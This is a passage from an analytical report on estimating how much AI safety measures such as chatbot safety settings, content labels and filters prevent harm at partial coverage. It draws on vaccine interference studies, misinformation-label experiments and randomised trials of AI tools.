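Hudgens and Halloran (2008) defined four effects for this situation, which Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, apply to vaccination campaigns. Suppose a town could vaccinate 20% or 50% of its residents, chosen at random, with these invented results:

| Coverage | Infections per 1,000 vaccinated | Infections per 1,000 unvaccinated | Infections per 1,000 residents |
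|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 400 | 360 |
| 50% | 100 | 250 | 175 |

The four effects compare different cells of this table:

| Effect | Comparison | Infections prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, at 20% coverage | Y(0; 20%) − Y(1; 20%) | 200 |
| Indirect, on the unvaccinated | Y(0; 20%) − Y(0; 50%) | 150 |
| Total | Y(0; 20%) − Y(1; 50%) | 300 |
| Overall | Y(20%) − Y(50%) | 185 |

The direct effect is what a resident gains from the vaccine while everyone else's status stays the same. The indirect effect is what an unvaccinated resident gains when others get vaccinated. The total effect combines the two for someone who gets vaccinated as part of the larger campaign. The overall effect is the population intervention effect with its sign reversed, because it counts infections prevented.

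Jia and colleagues prove that the overall effect is a weighted average over three groups of people. In the town, the 20% who would be vaccinated in either case gain 100 per 1,000 from the lower risk around them. The 30% whom only the larger campaign would reach gain the total effect of 300, and the 50% who remain unvaccinated gain 150. The overall effect is 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.5 × 150 = 185 per 1,000.

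An evaluator who had data only from the town at 20% coverage might multiply the direct effect by the increase in coverage. That would give 0.3 × 200 = 60 infections prevented per 1,000, less than a third of the correct figure. Researchers did this in several studies of COVID-19 vaccination and called the result a lower bound, because they expected indirect effects to add to the benefit. Jia and colleagues tested that claim in a simulated epidemic and found that it held when the infection and the vaccine stayed the same throughout. It failed when people's contacts or the infection's fatality rate rose on day 300. It also failed for raising coverage from 70% to 90% when the vaccine's protection wore off.

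Vaccination early in an epidemic leaves more people who have never been infected. If the danger grows later, they face it without the immunity that an earlier infection would have given them. In the simulation with a fading vaccine, 90% coverage could lead to more deaths than 70%. Jia and colleagues also cite a real case in which low coverage did harm. After Greece began vaccinating some of its children against rubella, the disease became more common among people aged 15 and over, and more babies were born with it.

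Even the direct effect is easy to overstate. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* examines a popular method that compares infection rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people over time. When a disease spreads easily and the vaccine works well, this method can substantially overestimate the infections prevented, because the unvaccinated group runs out of people who can still catch the disease.

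### What data from one population can show

Interference can arise without infection, for example when patients share the same nurses. In *Causal Inference When Counterfactuals Depend on the Proportion of All Subjects Exposed*, Miles, Petersen and van der Laan (2017) studied Kenyan clinics that moved some of the care of stable HIV patients from clinical officers to nurses. Each additional patient in the programme could leave the nurses with less time for the others, so a patient's outcome might depend on the proportion of patients enrolled, though not on which ones.

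A clinic has only one enrolment level at a time, so its records contain no outcomes at any other level. Miles and colleagues show that some standard estimates, including doubly robust ones, still measure the direct effect at the actual coverage level even if the analyst ignores interference. The records can also show what would happen if the clinic gave the same number of places to different patients, but predicting what would happen if it enrolled more patients requires additional assumptions or data from other clinics.

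With the proportion of patients enrolled held fixed, enrolment significantly reduced a patient's risk of dying or ceasing to attend in all but one clinic. Miles and colleagues caution that the clinics may have enrolled patients who were healthier in unrecorded ways. In three clinics, giving the places to the patients with the strongest immune systems would have produced better results than assigning them at random.

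The chatbot records in the previous section have the same limitation. They came from a month with 20% coverage, so the estimated 60% reduction in harmful events is a direct effect at 20%. Using it to predict the result of a campaign that raises coverage to 42% assumes that the risks to covered and uncovered users stay the same as coverage rises. Suppose the setting works by sending alerts to human reviewers, who can keep up with 20,000 users. If coverage grows to 42,000 users and the reviewers read no more alerts than before, the campaign may prevent no further harmful events, despite the large estimated reduction at 20%.

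Who adopts can matter as well as how many do. Papadogeorgou, Mealli and Zigler (2017), in *Causal inference for interfering units*, studied emission controls at American power plants, whose pollution drifts into areas around other plants. A government can offer incentives, but a plant's size and other features influence whether its owner installs the controls. Papadogeorgou and colleagues therefore defined the effects of raising average adoption while some plants remain more likely than others to adopt. An earlier analysis that ignored interference had found that the controls reduced nitrogen oxides but not ozone, which forms from those oxides. The new analysis gave meaningfully different results that fit the known chemistry better. Barkley, Hudgens and colleagues (2020), in *Causal inference from observational studies with clustered interference*, defined similar effects for cholera vaccination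 and applied them to data on more than 100,000 people in Bangladesh.

### Three coverage curves

A coverage curve plots the average outcome in the population against the coverage level. The population intervention effect is the difference in height between two points on the curve. Shirani, Luo and colleagues add time as a dimension in *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025), because an intervention's effects can take a while to spread. An experiment with one coverage level gives a single line on the resulting surface. From that line, they learn how effects pass between people and use this to estimate the rest of the surface, assuming the underlying process keeps the same form over time.

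Three curves of harmful events against coverage can share both endpoints and still differ greatly in the middle. Suppose, as in the chatbot setting, that there are 10 harmful events per 1,000 users at zero coverage and 4 at full coverage, so full coverage prevents 6 of the 10.

If there is no interference and uptake is random, the curve is a straight line. This is the proportional case.

With early gains, the first people covered also protect others. In a standard epidemic model in which each infected person at first infects two others, an outbreak reaches about 80% of an unvaccinated population. Giving 20% of people a perfect vaccine cuts this to 51%, and giving it to 50% prevents large outbreaks. Some digital harms, such as a fraud that uses each victim's account to reach new victims, might spread in a similar way.

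With late gains, partial coverage achieves little because the harm still occurs through whatever remains uncovered. The last column below assumes that coverage is the share of services covered and that each of the 6 preventable events involves a person who tries five services at random.

| Coverage | Proportional | Early gains | Late gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
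| 50% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Raising coverage from 20% to 50% prevents 1.8 events per 1,000 in the proportional case, 3.9 with early gains and 0.2 with late gains. Raising it from 90% to 100% prevents 0.6 per 1,000 in the proportional case, none with early gains and 2.5 with late gains. A company that assumed the benefit was always proportional to coverage could abandon a measure just before it began to work, or keep paying to extend one after additional coverage had stopped helping.

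### Misuse that moves between services

The late-gains column rests on a simple calculation. If a share c of services is protected and a person tries one at random, the chance of meeting the protection is c. If the person tries k services, independently and at random, every attempt meets the protection with probability

c × c × … × c = c^k.

At 90% coverage, protection holds 90% of the time against one attempt, 59% against five and 12% against twenty. For protection to hold 90% of the time, coverage would have to be 97.9% against five attempts and 99.5% against twenty.

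The formula suits a market with many services. If there are only ten services and nine are protected, a person who tries five different services has a 50% chance of finding the unprotected one, and a person who tries all ten is certain to find it. If people already know which service is unprotected, they do not have to search, and partial coverage may achieve nothing, in which case the curve stays flat until coverage reaches 100%.

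In real populations, some people try more services than others. Suppose 80% of the people who seek harmful help try one service and give up, while the other 20% try twenty. At 90% coverage, protection would hold for 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 74% of them. That average would be misleading if the people who try twenty services were responsible for most of the serious harm, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately. The same concern about rare catastrophes was a reason to put zero-coverage results first for some decisions.

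Displacement can still reduce harm if the unprotected services are less capable. Suppose each person who ends up on one does half the damage they would have done on a protected service without its protection. If each person makes up to twenty attempts and coverage is 90%, the measure stops 12% of people and halves the damage from the other 88%, so total harm falls by 56%. But an open-weight model only a few months behind the closed ones may not be much weaker.

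All these figures follow from assumptions about how people search, not from measurements. The textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* describes experiments that randomise coverage, which economists have used to measure displacement in other settings. Until someone measures how often people switch between AI services after a refusal, evaluators should show results for several values of k instead of choosing one.

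### Labels that change how people see unlabelled posts

Experiments on social media warnings provide evidence of interference. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people trust headlines without warnings more. The units here are headlines, and coverage is the share of false headlines with a warning.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the twelve false headlines with the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating for false headlines was 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, it was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones.

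In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was much more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Half of the headlines were false, and in the warning group 12 of those 16 had the stamp. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. People in the warning group would consider sharing 16.1% of the false headlines that had a stamp and 36.2% of those that didn't.

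A comparison within the warning group would overstate how much the stamps reduced sharing. People shared stamped false headlines 20.1 points less often than unstamped ones, which is the direct effect at 75% coverage. Multiplying by coverage would give an average reduction of 15.1 points across all false headlines. But part of the gap arose because the stamps made people more willing to share the unstamped headlines. The average with stamps was 0.75 × 16.1% + 0.25 × 36.2% = 21.1%, so the overall effect was a reduction of only 8.7 points.

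At low enough coverage, warnings could do more harm than good. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size at every level of coverage, stamping 20% of false headlines would raise average sharing from 29.8% to 32.2%. Under the same assumption, warnings would break even at about 32% coverage in the second experiment and 21% in the first. Pennycook and colleagues say that warnings would backfire if they reached fewer than a third of false headlines. They add that the effect on unstamped headlines may be smaller when people believe that most headlines go unchecked, so the real break-even point could be lower. Coverage is lowest when a story is new. According to a leaked 2017 email, Facebook took more than three days to apply its tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story.

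The interference seems to arise because some people take a missing label to mean that a headline has been verified. Researchers told participants in the second experiment that unchecked headlines would have no stamp, yet 38.3% of the warning group thought that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. In a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines, only 16.0% thought so. That group would share 26.9% of unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than people who saw no stamps at all. Adding the "TRUE" stamps therefore removed the harmful interference without stamping any more of the false headlines.

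Recent experiments have found a similar effect with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images seemed more authentic than they did in the group without labels, by about a fifth of that amount. If that ratio held at every coverage level and for AI images in particular, labels would have to cover more than about one AI image in six to make AI images look less authentic on average.

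*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which partial labelling also increased the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content. Labelling an image made people less willing to believe and share the post containing it, even when the post's claims were true.

For AI labels, the problem may persist at full coverage, because a false claim can appear next to a genuine photograph, which should never have an AI label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images but made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images. An evaluator who tests only posts with AI images would miss the second effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment for using only images that were both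 AI-generated and misleading.

The effect of a label can also depend on what people believe about the other items they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which all the Airbnb profiles were written by humans, but the researchers attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

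These experiments are good evidence that partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more credible, but much weaker evidence about how that effect changes with coverage. Pennycook and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues each compared no labels with labels on half or three-quarters of the relevant items, and nobody has measured the effect across the low levels of coverage that matter most for a new labelling scheme. Participants also answered survey questions about posts that researchers had chosen, and they may behave differently in their own feeds.

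### Risk compensation

People may take more risks because they feel protected. Researchers have argued for decades about whether seat belts make drivers less careful. A chatbot user might have riskier conversations with the safety setting on, or a parent might stop checking on a child once parental controls are on.

If only covered people change their behaviour, the coverage curve can stay straight but become less steep. The chatbot setting prevents 60% of harmful events, so covered users would have to do 2.5 times as much risky activity to cancel its benefit. If they did a quarter more, full coverage would prevent 5 events per 1,000 instead of 6. A bench test would not detect this change in behaviour, because it uses the same prompts with the setting on and off.

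Risk compensation becomes interference if uncovered people relax too, perhaps because news reports have convinced them that chatbots are now safe. The danger is greatest when coverage is low and publicity is high. At 20% coverage, the setting prevents 1.2 events per 1,000 users, while the uncovered users account for 8, so a 15% increase in risky activity among the uncovered would cancel the benefit. At 90% coverage, their activity would have to rise more than sixfold to do the same.

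The evidence for risk compensation with AI safeguards is far weaker than the evidence on partial labels. The labelling experiments come closest, but they measured what people believed about unlabelled posts, not whether people took more risks. Jia and colleagues' simulations show that a rise in contacts can undermine a vaccination campaign, but the rise was an input to the model rather than an effect of vaccination. Risk compensation is therefore a hypothesis to test. It belongs in a sensitivity analysis, with break-even figures like the 15% above, and should not change the central estimate until someone has measured it.

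### Working out which curve applies

How the harm happens is the best initial guide to the shape of the curve. If it is an accident that affects only the user, such as bad medical advice, a straight line is a reasonable assumption. As coverage rises, gains are likely to come early if victims pass the harm on, and late if the person causing the harm can choose where to go. The same filter can have different curves for different harms, so it may need one estimate for accidents and another for deliberate misuse.

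Data on uncovered people can test which case applies. In the proportional case, their rate of harm stays the same as coverage rises. It falls if there are early gains and rises if harm is moving towards the uncovered. To detect displacement between services, the evaluator can check whether misuse attempts increase on unprotected services after others add a safeguard.

Selective uptake can make a setting appear to raise risk for the people without it. Suppose the chatbot setting covers 5% of high-risk users and 23.75% of low-risk users, as in the earlier example. The users without it then have 11.4 harmful events per 1,000, compared with 10 before launch, although nobody's risk has gone up. The rate is higher because mostly low-risk users took up the setting, which left a larger share of high-risk users in the uncovered group. The evaluator should therefore compare uncovered people within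 the same risk group.

Comparing several separate populations is better than following one over time, because other things change during that time too. Miles and colleagues estimated the direct effect in each Kenyan clinic and then checked whether it varied with the proportion of patients enrolled. They found no significant relationship, but they had too few clinics to rule one out. Clinics with high enrolment may also differ from the others in ways that affect patients, so experiments that randomise coverage are more convincing.

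### What to report when only the endpoints are known

Many evaluators will have results only with a safeguard fully on and fully off. They can still report the full-coverage effect, but an estimate for expected coverage depends on how the outcome changes between those two points, which nobody has measured. For the measure with endpoints of 10 and 4, the effect of going from 0% to 50% coverage is −3.0 per 1,000 if the change follows a straight line, −6.0 if the gains come early, −0.2 if people try five services, and zero if people know where the unprotected services are.

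For accidental harm, I would report the −3.0 and label it "assuming no interference". For deliberate misuse, the report should give the effect for one, five and twenty attempts rather than use the straight line as the central estimate, and should say that the effect could be zero if people know where to go. Even the range from zero to the full-coverage effect is safe to report only if partial coverage never increases harm. The experiments on warnings suggest that it sometimes does, so a report on a labelling scheme should allow for a small increase in harm at low coverage.

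The endpoints may be less certain than they look, because a bench test with the safeguard on records how a model responds to one prompt at a time. It doesn't account for fraud that would have spread to other users, or for people who would have gone to another service. It therefore measures roughly a direct effect, which can differ from the effect of covering a whole population.

At 50% coverage, the three curves predict 7.0, 4.0 and 9.8 events per 1,000. These predictions are far enough apart that a single rough measurement at that level could rule out at least one of the curves.

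## Trials and rollouts that measure the effect at a given uptake

To measure a safeguard's effect at 50% coverage, an evaluator needs a study in which only some people have the safeguard, and a bench test can't create that condition. Such studies differ mainly in how much the researcher controls.

| Design | What the researcher controls | Coverage at which it measures the effect | Main weakness |
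|---|---|---|---|
| Measure forced on or off | Whether each person or system has it | 0% and 100% | No information on who would use it |
| Randomised offer | Who receives an offer | Whatever uptake the offer produces among participants | Misses most interference |
| Randomised coverage | The share of each group that receives an offer | Several levels | Needs many separate groups |
| Staged rollout | When each group gets the measure | Whatever level the launch produces | Early groups may differ from late ones |
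| Ordinary records with g-computation | Nothing | Levels similar to those in the records | Unrecorded differences between people with and without the measure |

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Suppose the chatbot company takes 20,000 users and shows a random half of them a screen that offers the safety setting. Of the 10,000 who see the screen, 60% turn the setting on. Over the next month, the group shown the screen has 64 harmful events and the other group has 100, or 6.4 and 10 per 1,000 users. The offer therefore prevented 3.6 events per 1,000 users who received it.

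This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a measure, whether or not people then use it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines the term for trials of AI tools and notes that this effect is typically smaller than the effect per user, because people who don't adopt the tool dilute it. A planner should usually keep that dilution, though an engineer may want to remove it. If the company plans to launch the setting by showing everyone the same screen, and there is no interference, −3.6 per 1,000 is already the population intervention effect.

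Dividing 3.6 by the uptake of 0.60 gives the effect per user, which is 6 events prevented per 1,000 users of the setting. This assumes that the screen changed nothing for the 40% who declined, and that nobody in the other group had the setting. If 10% of that group had found it on their own, the offer would have raised use by 50 percentage points, and the evaluator would have to divide by 0.50. The result describes people who turn the setting on because of the offer. The trial provides no evidence of what the setting would do for those who declined it.

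A per-protocol effect is the effect if everyone had followed the plan for their group. The common way to estimate it is to drop the people who didn't follow the plan, which can undo the benefit of randomisation. Suppose the 60% who accept the offer are cautious people who would have had 8 events per 1,000 without the setting, while the 40% who decline have 13. The average is still 10. If the setting prevents 60% of events, the rate among those who accept falls to 3.2. An evaluator who dropped everyone who declined would compare 3.2 with the other group's 10 and conclude that the setting prevents 6.8 events per 1,000 users, when it prevents 4.8. Comparing everyone offered the setting with everyone not offered it avoids this mistake. The offered group has 7.12 events per 1,000, which is 2.88 fewer than 10, and dividing 2.88 by the 0.60 who accepted gives 4.8.

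Now suppose the company puts the setting in a menu, where it expects 20% of users to turn it on. Rescaling the original result gives 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 events prevented per 1,000 users. This is right only if the people who find the menu resemble the people who accepted the offer and there is no interference. If the people who find the menu were mainly low-risk users, as in the earlier example of selective uptake, the setting would prevent only about 0.5 events per 1,000.

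Interference is easy to overlook here because the trial's 60% is the share of users offered the setting who turned it on, not the share of all users who have it. If the company has 10 million users, the 6,000 who turned it on are 0.06% of them. The trial measured the setting's effect when almost nobody had it, so it can't show what happens when a large share of users do.

Low uptake also means that a trial needs more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the setting's effect at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,000 users in each group if it could force the setting on for one group and off for the other. It would need about 10,000 per group at 60% uptake and about 100,000 at 20%. These figures assume that no user has more than one harmful event in the month. A company with millions of users can run the largest trial, and should probably run it with the menu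 it plans to launch, because it then wouldn't need to rescale the result. A small research team will usually have to measure the effect at high uptake and justify the rescaling.

### AI trials that recorded use

Several recent trials of AI tools report both who had access and who used the tool. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered some outpatients at a large public hospital in China a medical chatbot to consult before their appointment. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. The offer cut the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. For patients who used the chatbot, the estimated effects were a 27-point drop in the share of visits with a prescription and a 16-point rise in the share with a test.

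If the hospital persuaded half of its patients to use the chatbot, simple rescaling would predict a fall in prescriptions of about 13.5 points. This assumes that new users would respond like the original ones, who were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Most additional users would have to come from groups that were less interested the first time, and an older patient with a long-standing prescription, for example, might respond differently.

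A trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba gives a stronger reason for caution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 customer service agents, about half of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. On an average day, an agent with access used it in 28.7% of chats, but 17.9% of these agents never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The estimated effect of going from no use to use in every chat was 0.184, more than four times as large.

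Agents with low ratings before the trial used the assistant more and gained more from it. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. If Alibaba raised use by pressing its best agents to accept the suggestions, the extra use could make service worse, although rescaling would predict an improvement. Ni and colleagues also found no significant effect of access on agents who never used the assistant, which supports the assumption behind dividing by uptake.

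The effect per user depends on how "use" is defined. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers in 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Workers assigned to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. More than 90% of them tried it at least once, so if one use counts as uptake, the effect per user is about 1.4 hours. Dillon and colleagues instead counted workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and for them the estimated effect was 3.6 hours. The larger figure may be too high, because the calculation attributes to regular users any time that occasional users saved.

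The same trial shows that uptake in one organisation can be a poor forecast of uptake in another. Workers with access used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, but the average for individual firms ranged from 6.3% to 75%. A worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's earlier habits did. A safety team that pilots a measure at a single company could therefore get a precise estimate of uptake that is badly wrong for another.

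How researchers record use also matters, though perhaps less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use AI raised use by 65.9 percentage points according to account records and by 60.9 points according to students' own reports. Dividing the effect of permission by 60.9 points instead of 65.9 would make any estimated effect per user about 8% larger.

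One AI safety trial defined its "per-protocol" group by attendance, regardless of how much participants used AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to AI models for eight weeks of laboratory tasks, while 76 others had only the internet. The main outcome, completing a core set of tasks, did not differ significantly between the groups (5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without). The per-protocol analysis covered the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

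On one of the individual tasks, 68.8% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those not assigned to it, a difference that was not quite significant (P = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). I give more weight to the first comparison because having AI may have influenced who kept coming. Almost equal numbers in each group fell short of the attendance threshold, but the kinds of people who did may have differed between groups.

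Selection can also happen before a trial starts. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for software developers from an earlier trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger among developers and tasks that were not in the trial. Dividing by uptake can't correct for this selection, because the missing people are in neither group.

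### Uptake of an AI system and uptake of a safeguard

Nearly all of these figures describe the uptake of an AI system, which affects a forecast differently from the uptake of a safety measure. Suppose 300,000 people in a city use the chatbot and 20% of them have the setting on. At 8.8 harmful events per 1,000 users a month, there are 2,640 events a month, and the setting prevents another 360. If the number of users doubles and 20% of them still have the setting on, the rate per 1,000 users stays the same, but the monthly totals double to 5,280 events and 720 prevented.

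A trial can have high uptake of an AI system but zero coverage of its safeguards. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day to models whose safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) were switched off. The results are evidence of what the models add without those filters, but they don't show how much the filters would prevent.

The hospital chatbot, by contrast, had caution built in. Its replies contained a warning in 87.6% of the cases where they mentioned antibiotics. A developer could fairly describe this caution as covering every conversation, but it reached patients before only 17.1% of the visits for which the hospital offered the chatbot. Its coverage is therefore 100% if the target population is conversations, but 17.1% if it is patients.

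Trials of optional safety measures are much rarer. The closest recent example is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a field study of a browser extension that flags possible problems in a chatbot's answers, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. Of 134 eligible people, 45 (34%) installed it and completed both weeks of the study. Participants could earn up to $100, so uptake in an unpaid launch would probably be far lower.

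In the first week the extension checked answers without showing its warnings, and in the second week it showed them. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. The study had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have influenced the results. It also can't estimate an intention-to-treat effect, because the extension collected the data, so people who never installed it have no recorded outcomes. A trial could avoid this by randomly inviting half of the eligible people to install the extension and measuring outcomes in both halves without it, for example by survey.

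### Randomised coverage and staged rollouts

The hospital trial also randomised physicians to test for interference. Before offering the chatbot to any patients, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 117 of the 179 physicians to see some patients with access to it and the other 62 to see only patients without access. If well-prepared patients had led physicians to prescribe less in general, patients without access would have received fewer prescriptions from the first group than from the second. The researchers found no such difference.

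This is good evidence against interference at the trial's coverage, which was very low. Half of the online bookings with the first group of physicians included an offer of the chatbot, patients used it before 17.1% of those visits, and about a third of the hospital's patients did not book online. Only about 6% of these physicians' visits therefore involved a patient who had used the chatbot. Physicians may not change how they work when one patient in 17 has used it, but they might if half of their patients had.

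A researcher has to vary coverage on purpose to learn about higher levels. The chatbot company could recruit 90 schools and offer the setting to a quarter of pupils in 30 of them, half in another 30, and everyone in the rest. If 60% of pupils accept the offer, coverage will be 15%, 30% and 60%. The average harm in each set of schools gives one point on the coverage curve. Comparing pupils who got no offer in the first two sets shows whether their risk depends on how many others have the setting.

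Offers alone can't raise coverage above 60% in this example, so a test at 80% would need a different action, such as a new default. Precision depends more on the number of schools than on the number of pupils, because pupils at the same school are affected by the same local events. No trial within schools would detect misuse that moves to another company's chatbot.

Companies could often get similar evidence from launches they are planning anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. One called phased launches an underused opportunity, since a company often can't give a new product to everyone at once. Alibaba's experiment was much like a phased launch, in that the company gave its assistant to a random half of the agents in the trial for four weeks, then launched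 it for all agents the day after the trial ended.

Suppose the chatbot company randomly assigns ten regions to get the setting as a default in March and ten others to get it in June. Between February and April, harmful events fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 users in the early regions and rise from 10 to 10.5 in the late regions. The late regions show that harm would have increased without the launch, so the launch prevented 3.5 events per 1,000 users, not just the 3 by which the rate fell. The comparison ends in June, so it can't show whether users later turn the setting off or find ways around it.

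If the company let the most enthusiastic regions go first instead of choosing the order at random, the early regions might differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Microsoft's launch of coding agents in early 2026 was not randomised. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that engineers who adopted the agents completed about 24% more code changes than they would have without them. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the analysis accounts for differences between adopters and other engineers.

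The study's uptake data are more useful here because they cover every engineer who could have adopted one of the tools, Copilot CLI. The study also separated trying the tool from keeping it, defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who had often used an older Copilot product were more likely to try the new one but less likely to keep it.

Uptake also appeared to spread between colleagues. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it as if none had. People who work together may also adopt the same tool because they do similar work. If uptake does spread, a small pilot might underestimate uptake after a full launch, when many more colleagues have the product. Dillon and colleagues found that the share of coworkers with Copilot barely predicted how often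 someone used it, but the typical worker in their trial had only one close coworker with access. I expect the effect to be weaker for a private safety setting that colleagues never see than for a coding tool.

### Trachoma and minimum coverage targets

When no experiment is possible, g-computation can estimate effects at many coverage levels from survey data. Trachoma is an infectious eye disease that can cause blindness, and health agencies fight it partly by improving access to water and latrines. To find out how much coverage is enough, Sullivan, Harding-Esch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring water, sanitation, and hygiene coverage targets*, used 574 district surveys from 16 countries, with roughly 100,000 to 250,000 people in each district.

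They first fitted a model of each child's risk of active trachoma. It included whether the household had water for face-washing within a 30-minute round trip, whether the adults used a latrine, and how common both were in the district. They then used the model to estimate the effect of raising every district below a minimum coverage target to that target, for targets from 5% to 100% in steps of five points. In the 333 districts that had not yet met the goal for eliminating the disease, 4.7% of children had active trachoma. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points for some targets.

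| Minimum coverage | Nearby water | Latrine use | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| 65% | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| 85% | −1.6 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| 100% | −1.6 | −2.3 | −3.1 |

A planner would choose water if only 65% coverage were achievable, and latrines if 100% were. But the comparison between households seems to favour latrines at any level of coverage, because children had 15% lower odds of trachoma if the adults in their household used a latrine and 6% lower odds if the household had nearby water. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that latrines protect a community mainly once there is too little exposed waste for flies to breed in, while water helps each household more directly.

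The horizontal axis here is a minimum target, so these curves differ slightly from the coverage curves in the previous section. A low target changes little partly because few districts fall below it, but that explains only some of the acceleration for latrines. Between targets of 40% and 65%, each five-point step lowered trachoma by about 0.04 points. Between 80% and 100%, each step lowered it by more than 0.3 points, about eight times as much, although only a little over twice as many districts were below the target.

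The estimates are uncertain where they matter most. At 100% coverage, the 95% confidence interval for water runs from a 2.9-point fall to a 0.5-point rise. The results were inconclusive in the 241 districts that had already met the elimination goal. The method also assumes that how coverage rises makes no difference, so a latrine from a government programme would protect as well as one a family chose to build.

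### A grant that most households already had

*Modeling Cash Plus Other Psychosocial and Structural Interventions to Prevent HIV*, the South African study introduced earlier, followed 2,328 girls and young women for up to four years. Its model predicted that 4.9% would acquire HIV if all their households received the child support grant and 8.4% if none did, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. In the model, raising coverage from the observed 79.7% to 100% would lower the risk only from 5.6% to 5.0%. The scaling rule gives a reduction of 0.7 points, close to the model's 0.6. The confidence intervals for both differences include zero, so the study does not establish that the grant prevents HIV.

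The effect of school attendance differed even more between the two comparisons. The predicted risk was 9.5 points lower if everyone had high attendance than if no one did, the largest effect of any factor in the study. Compared with actual attendance, the reduction was 0.4 points, because about 94% of the records already showed high attendance.

The trial that supplied the data paid families if their daughters attended school, and it found no effect on HIV. The analysts suggest that the payments may have added little because about 80% of households already received the grant. A safety team could get a similar result if it tested a new filter on users who already had a good one.

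Epidemiologists sometimes simulate how individuals behave and infect each other to estimate the effects of coverage levels or combinations of measures that nobody has tried. *Modeling the Impact of Social Determinants of Health on HIV* describes a simulation of 163 HIV prevention packages, with different levels of uptake for each measure. Such simulations can include interference, but their results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

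### Why results from AI trials go out of date

A vaccine trial tests a product that stays the same, on people who can't easily get it elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts in July and August 2025 who described how AI trials differ. The 16 studies the experts discussed, six of them on biology and biological risk, had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size would be likely to miss a modest effect even if everyone used the AI.

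The model can change during the study. One expert noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial is still a fair comparison, but it measures the effect of a changing system over that period. If only some participants have the new version, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment. The experts' main remedy was for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. In a trial of a safeguard, the underlying model also needs to stay fixed, because if it starts to refuse more requests by itself, there is less harm for the safeguard to prevent.

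Participants also vary in skill. An expert at an AI company said that complete novices may gain little from a model at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can measure skill at the start, balance it between the groups, or train everyone. Training makes the groups more alike, but the result then applies to trained users, who may be a minority after launch.

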